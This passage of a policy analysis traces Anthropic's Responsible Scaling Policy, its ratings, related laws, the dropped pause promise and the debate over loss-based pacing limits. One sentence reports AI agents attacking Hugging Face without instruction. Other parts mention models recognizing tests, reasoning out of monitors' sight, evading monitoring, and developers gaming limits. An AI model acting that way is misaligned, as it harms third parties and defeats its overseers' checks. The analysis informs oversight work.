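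Anthropic scored 90 percent for letting staff raise concerns safely, 77 percent for promising to share test results, and 75 percent for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post no other company described in comparable detail. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or check decisions made by others. Banking and other risky industries usually separate these roles, because people who want a project to go ahead are poor judges of its dangers. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Kaplan approved releases, interpreted unclear passages, and received reports of breaches.

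Anthropic did worse on independent checks. It scored 25 percent both for having someone whose job was to challenge management and for oversight by a risk committee of the board. OpenAI scored 90 percent for committee oversight because a committee of its board could reverse its leaders' decisions. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

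These scores measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues warned that promises may not match practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covered safety more broadly and also gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranking it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Both ratings support the view that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, but not the stronger view that its own judgment was a good substitute for an independent check. OpenAI's rules suggest that a stronger check was possible for a company in the same business.

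### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

By early 2026, the hardest judgment was whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

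In May 2025, Anthropic had responded to doubt by treating the model as over the threshold, but this time it acknowledged growing doubt and still decided that the model was below it. The policy allowed both decisions because Anthropic itself judged whether it had shown that a model was far enough below a threshold. SaferAI's criticism was much stronger here than it had been for Claude Opus 4. If the 50 percent test had still applied, outsiders could at least have disputed a number.

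Anthropic supplemented its judgment with a sabotage risk report, which examines whether a model might act on goals of its own against the interests of its developer or users. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 with the announcement. The report covered much of the same ground as the written case on misaligned goals that the policy would have required above the threshold, so a mistake about whether the model had crossed the threshold would have mattered less.

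An outside organization, METR, also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a type of published assessment that the company introduced later that month with version 3.0. METR evaluated the argument itself, which the yearly compliance reviews under version 2.2 would not have covered. It first assessed the section as it stood on April 27. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

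METR still had some doubts. Part of the evidence came from a survey, and METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. For instance, a model might make every researcher at Anthropic much faster without being able to replace even the most junior one.

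## Whether rivals and governments followed, and why the pause promise was dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic's statement *The case for targeted regulation* called policies like the RSP a prototype for regulation, as Kaplan had told the Senate a year earlier. The statement made three recommendations. First, companies should have to publish such policies, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and there should be some way to verify what they published. Second, lawmakers should give companies a reason to write strong policies, for instance by naming the dangers a policy must address, because a company could meet the publication requirement with a very weak one. Third, the rules should be narrow and simple. Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months, by about April 2026.

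The proposal did not ask for a legal duty to pause. Kaplan's incentive argument works only if something stops a company from rewriting its own rule, and a duty to publish the rule doesn't do that. Anthropic wrote that it was "fundamentally convinced" that companies could comply with such policies and stay competitive. Sixteen months later, it dropped the pause promise, partly because of competition.

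### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, resemble the first part of the proposal. So does the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Published framework | Thresholds | Pause | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, and the company must follow it | The company sets its own | Not required | The company describes its use of outside assessors, but needs no audit |
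| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Yes, and the company must follow it | The company sets its own | Not required | Much the same as California, plus a state oversight office |
| EU code | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary | The company sets its own, based mainly on capabilities | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

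New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law omits it. The EU code comes closest to an if-then commitment, though the company that wants to proceed is also the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But the law does little to deter the developer from weakening that framework, which only requires publishing the new version and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for laws like this one, so the RSP can remain voluntary.

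The two state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has asked since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. Without that change, a law modeled partly on the RSP could fail to cover some of the models the RSP was meant to address.

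There was still no comparable federal law when Anthropic rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The 2024 proposal had already suggested that federal rules could override state rules.

### Which rivals followed

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both linked dangerous capabilities to safeguards. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to publish policies of this kind.

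Some rivals also promised to stop under certain conditions. The first version of OpenAI's framework ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind said that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or deployment, or use additional protocols. Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development at its highest risk level. The Seoul signatories agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. Anthropic's rivals had therefore accepted a conditional pause, at least on paper. In 2025, however, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had done in 2024.

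Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that the principles behind such policies had helped inform the laws. The order of events fits these claims, but METR was also promoting the same idea to the whole industry, and the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. These efforts could have produced similar policies even if Anthropic had published nothing.

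Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes one way Anthropic might influence other companies. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei gives no example involving a pause, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. The evidence shows that rivals adopted policies of the same form, but not how much of this they would have done without Anthropic.

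### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

The first condition is hard to check because the leading companies keep their strongest models private. Even Anthropic had no capability score for the model OpenAI was using internally in November 2026, according to 机器之心. The promise to match competitors is weak for a different reason, since it requires less of Anthropic if its competitors do less.

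Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the industry. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how its models could cause harm, what protects against this and how much risk remains. The report must also discuss any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding" and promises to grade its own progress toward them.

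Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported to settle the question gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which considered its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining ASL-4 to make compliance easy would have undermined the policy's intent.

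These are good reasons to think that a lone pause could have lasted for years, but they do not show that going ahead would be safe. In 2023, Anthropic expected that the higher levels might be too hard for one company, and hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by then. It dropped the promise to pause after concluding that this hope had largely failed, which was the situation in which the promise mattered most.

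### Kaplan's defense of the rewrite

Kaplan defended the change in an interview with TIME. He said Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a "U-turn".

This partly matches what Kaplan said in 2023, when he told the Senate that cautious researchers must not fall far behind the frontier. Anthropic had also always said the policy would evolve. If a less careful company would build the same model a few months later, Anthropic might prevent little harm by pausing alone and lose its influence over how the industry develops.

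The 2023 policy ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse for not pausing, but in 2026 Kaplan gave competition as a reason not to promise a pause at all. Anthropic reversed its position on the pause, though it kept its broader aim of staying at the frontier while managing the risks. The reversal began in 2024, when Anthropic widened the exception for competitors.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft with Anthropic's permission. He told TIME that the change was understandable but showed how unprepared society was for the risks. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's uncertainty over Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the old thresholds were already unreliable as a warning. Still, they required a company to decide whether a model had crossed them and to explain its decision.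 Successive Risk Reports could each describe slightly more danger than the last without forcing anyone to act.

GovAI gave the new policy a mixed review because it offers more reporting but weaker commitments. Oliver Habryka argued that a promise Anthropic can revise whenever it wants is not a commitment. Karnofsky answered that a company must be able to fix bad rules, and he preferred ambitious but achievable goals.

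One Roadmap goal supports Karnofsky's approach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in February 2026 the company set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run from April to September, and declared the goal met on October 6. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the nonbinding target seems to have produced useful work.

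However, meeting that goal did not require Anthropic to give up a model or fall behind a rival. People need commitments most when they will later have strong reasons to back out, and Anthropic did back out of its promise to pause. Habryka's objection therefore applies more strongly to that promise than to the policy as a whole.

### The return of slowing down

Seven months after the rewrite, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His other reason was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to, and he feared that a more capable group could cause catastrophic damage.

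Amodei distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument supports Kaplan's premise that safety research needs capable models, but it also means the time to slow down comes when competition is most intense.

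Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was then winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

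Anthropic's prospectus had warned that the company might "imminently" meet one of the policy's thresholds, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told regulators it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory.

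The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. The day before Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, the Center for AI Safety released another statement about the company's risk-taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #86*, 2026).

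Anthropic crossed the new policy's threshold and went public nine days later. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the similar AI R&D-5 threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky thought might mean pausing for years.

On November 30, Anthropic did announce that it would postpone training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

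Anthropic had therefore slowed down alone nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. This counts against the view that the company would never accept a delay without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a long pause, because six weeks is short and the company can decide when the delay ends. The rise in the share price suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much damage.

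### Kaplan's objection to a limit based on loss

Companies that want to slow down together need to agree on what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

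Loss is useful because it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary tests do, and can signal new skills before anyone has tested for them. It can also change quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

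Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's loss figures, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss, which his scaling paper had helped make a standard measure of progress, would not work well as a limit by itself.

His main objection was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3, 0.876 compared with 0.902. But o3 scored higher, 149 compared with 137, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked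 GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer could change its training method so that the raw model predicted text worse but the finished product was just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Lowering a model's scores on tests of useful abilities, however, would usually mean selling a worse product or lying about the results.

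His last objection was that a limit on pretraining could push companies toward smaller raw models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. If one of the thousands of training tasks rewards the wrong behavior, more training on it can make that behavior worse. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behavior improved with size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, according to 机器之心. He called this preliminary because the largest model was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested. He also acknowledged that stronger raw models carry a risk of their own, since they can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it.

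The example of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that a limit on loss wouldn't be enough on its own, but it could still be useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agreed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game such a limit, and they preferred other ways of slowing down. They still thought a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for the next few months, would be good. Pachocki had also listed progress outside pretraining as a problem and wanted to use other measurements too, so he and Kaplan mostly disagree about how much weight to give loss.

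Kaplan wanted to keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including for models the public can't use. He also discussed Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14, according to Nolan.

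### Whether this would be a collective if-then rule

Amodei's proposal for legislation comes closest to the original idea. He called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve accordingly (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is an if-then commitment that a company could not rewrite by itself. Because it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors in the same country, it would answer the objection Kaplan raised in February.

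Kaplan's measures could help define the "if", but companies and governments would still have to agree on the levels at which a developer must stop. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research would be especially hard to turn into a rule. Anthropic struggled to judge this speedup for its own models in 2026, even with full access to its data. Several companies with different methods and a lot of money at stake would probably find it harder to agree on an estimate.

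The "then" part of these if-then commitments is less settled. Under Pachocki's proposal, a limit stays in place until researchers reach a safety milestone, which preserves the incentive Kaplan described to the Senate in 2023. A waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if the company has built no new safeguards. It gives evaluators time to find problems, but it needs another rule for what happens if they find one. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators could verify and report a breach, but their role did not include stopping a company. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.
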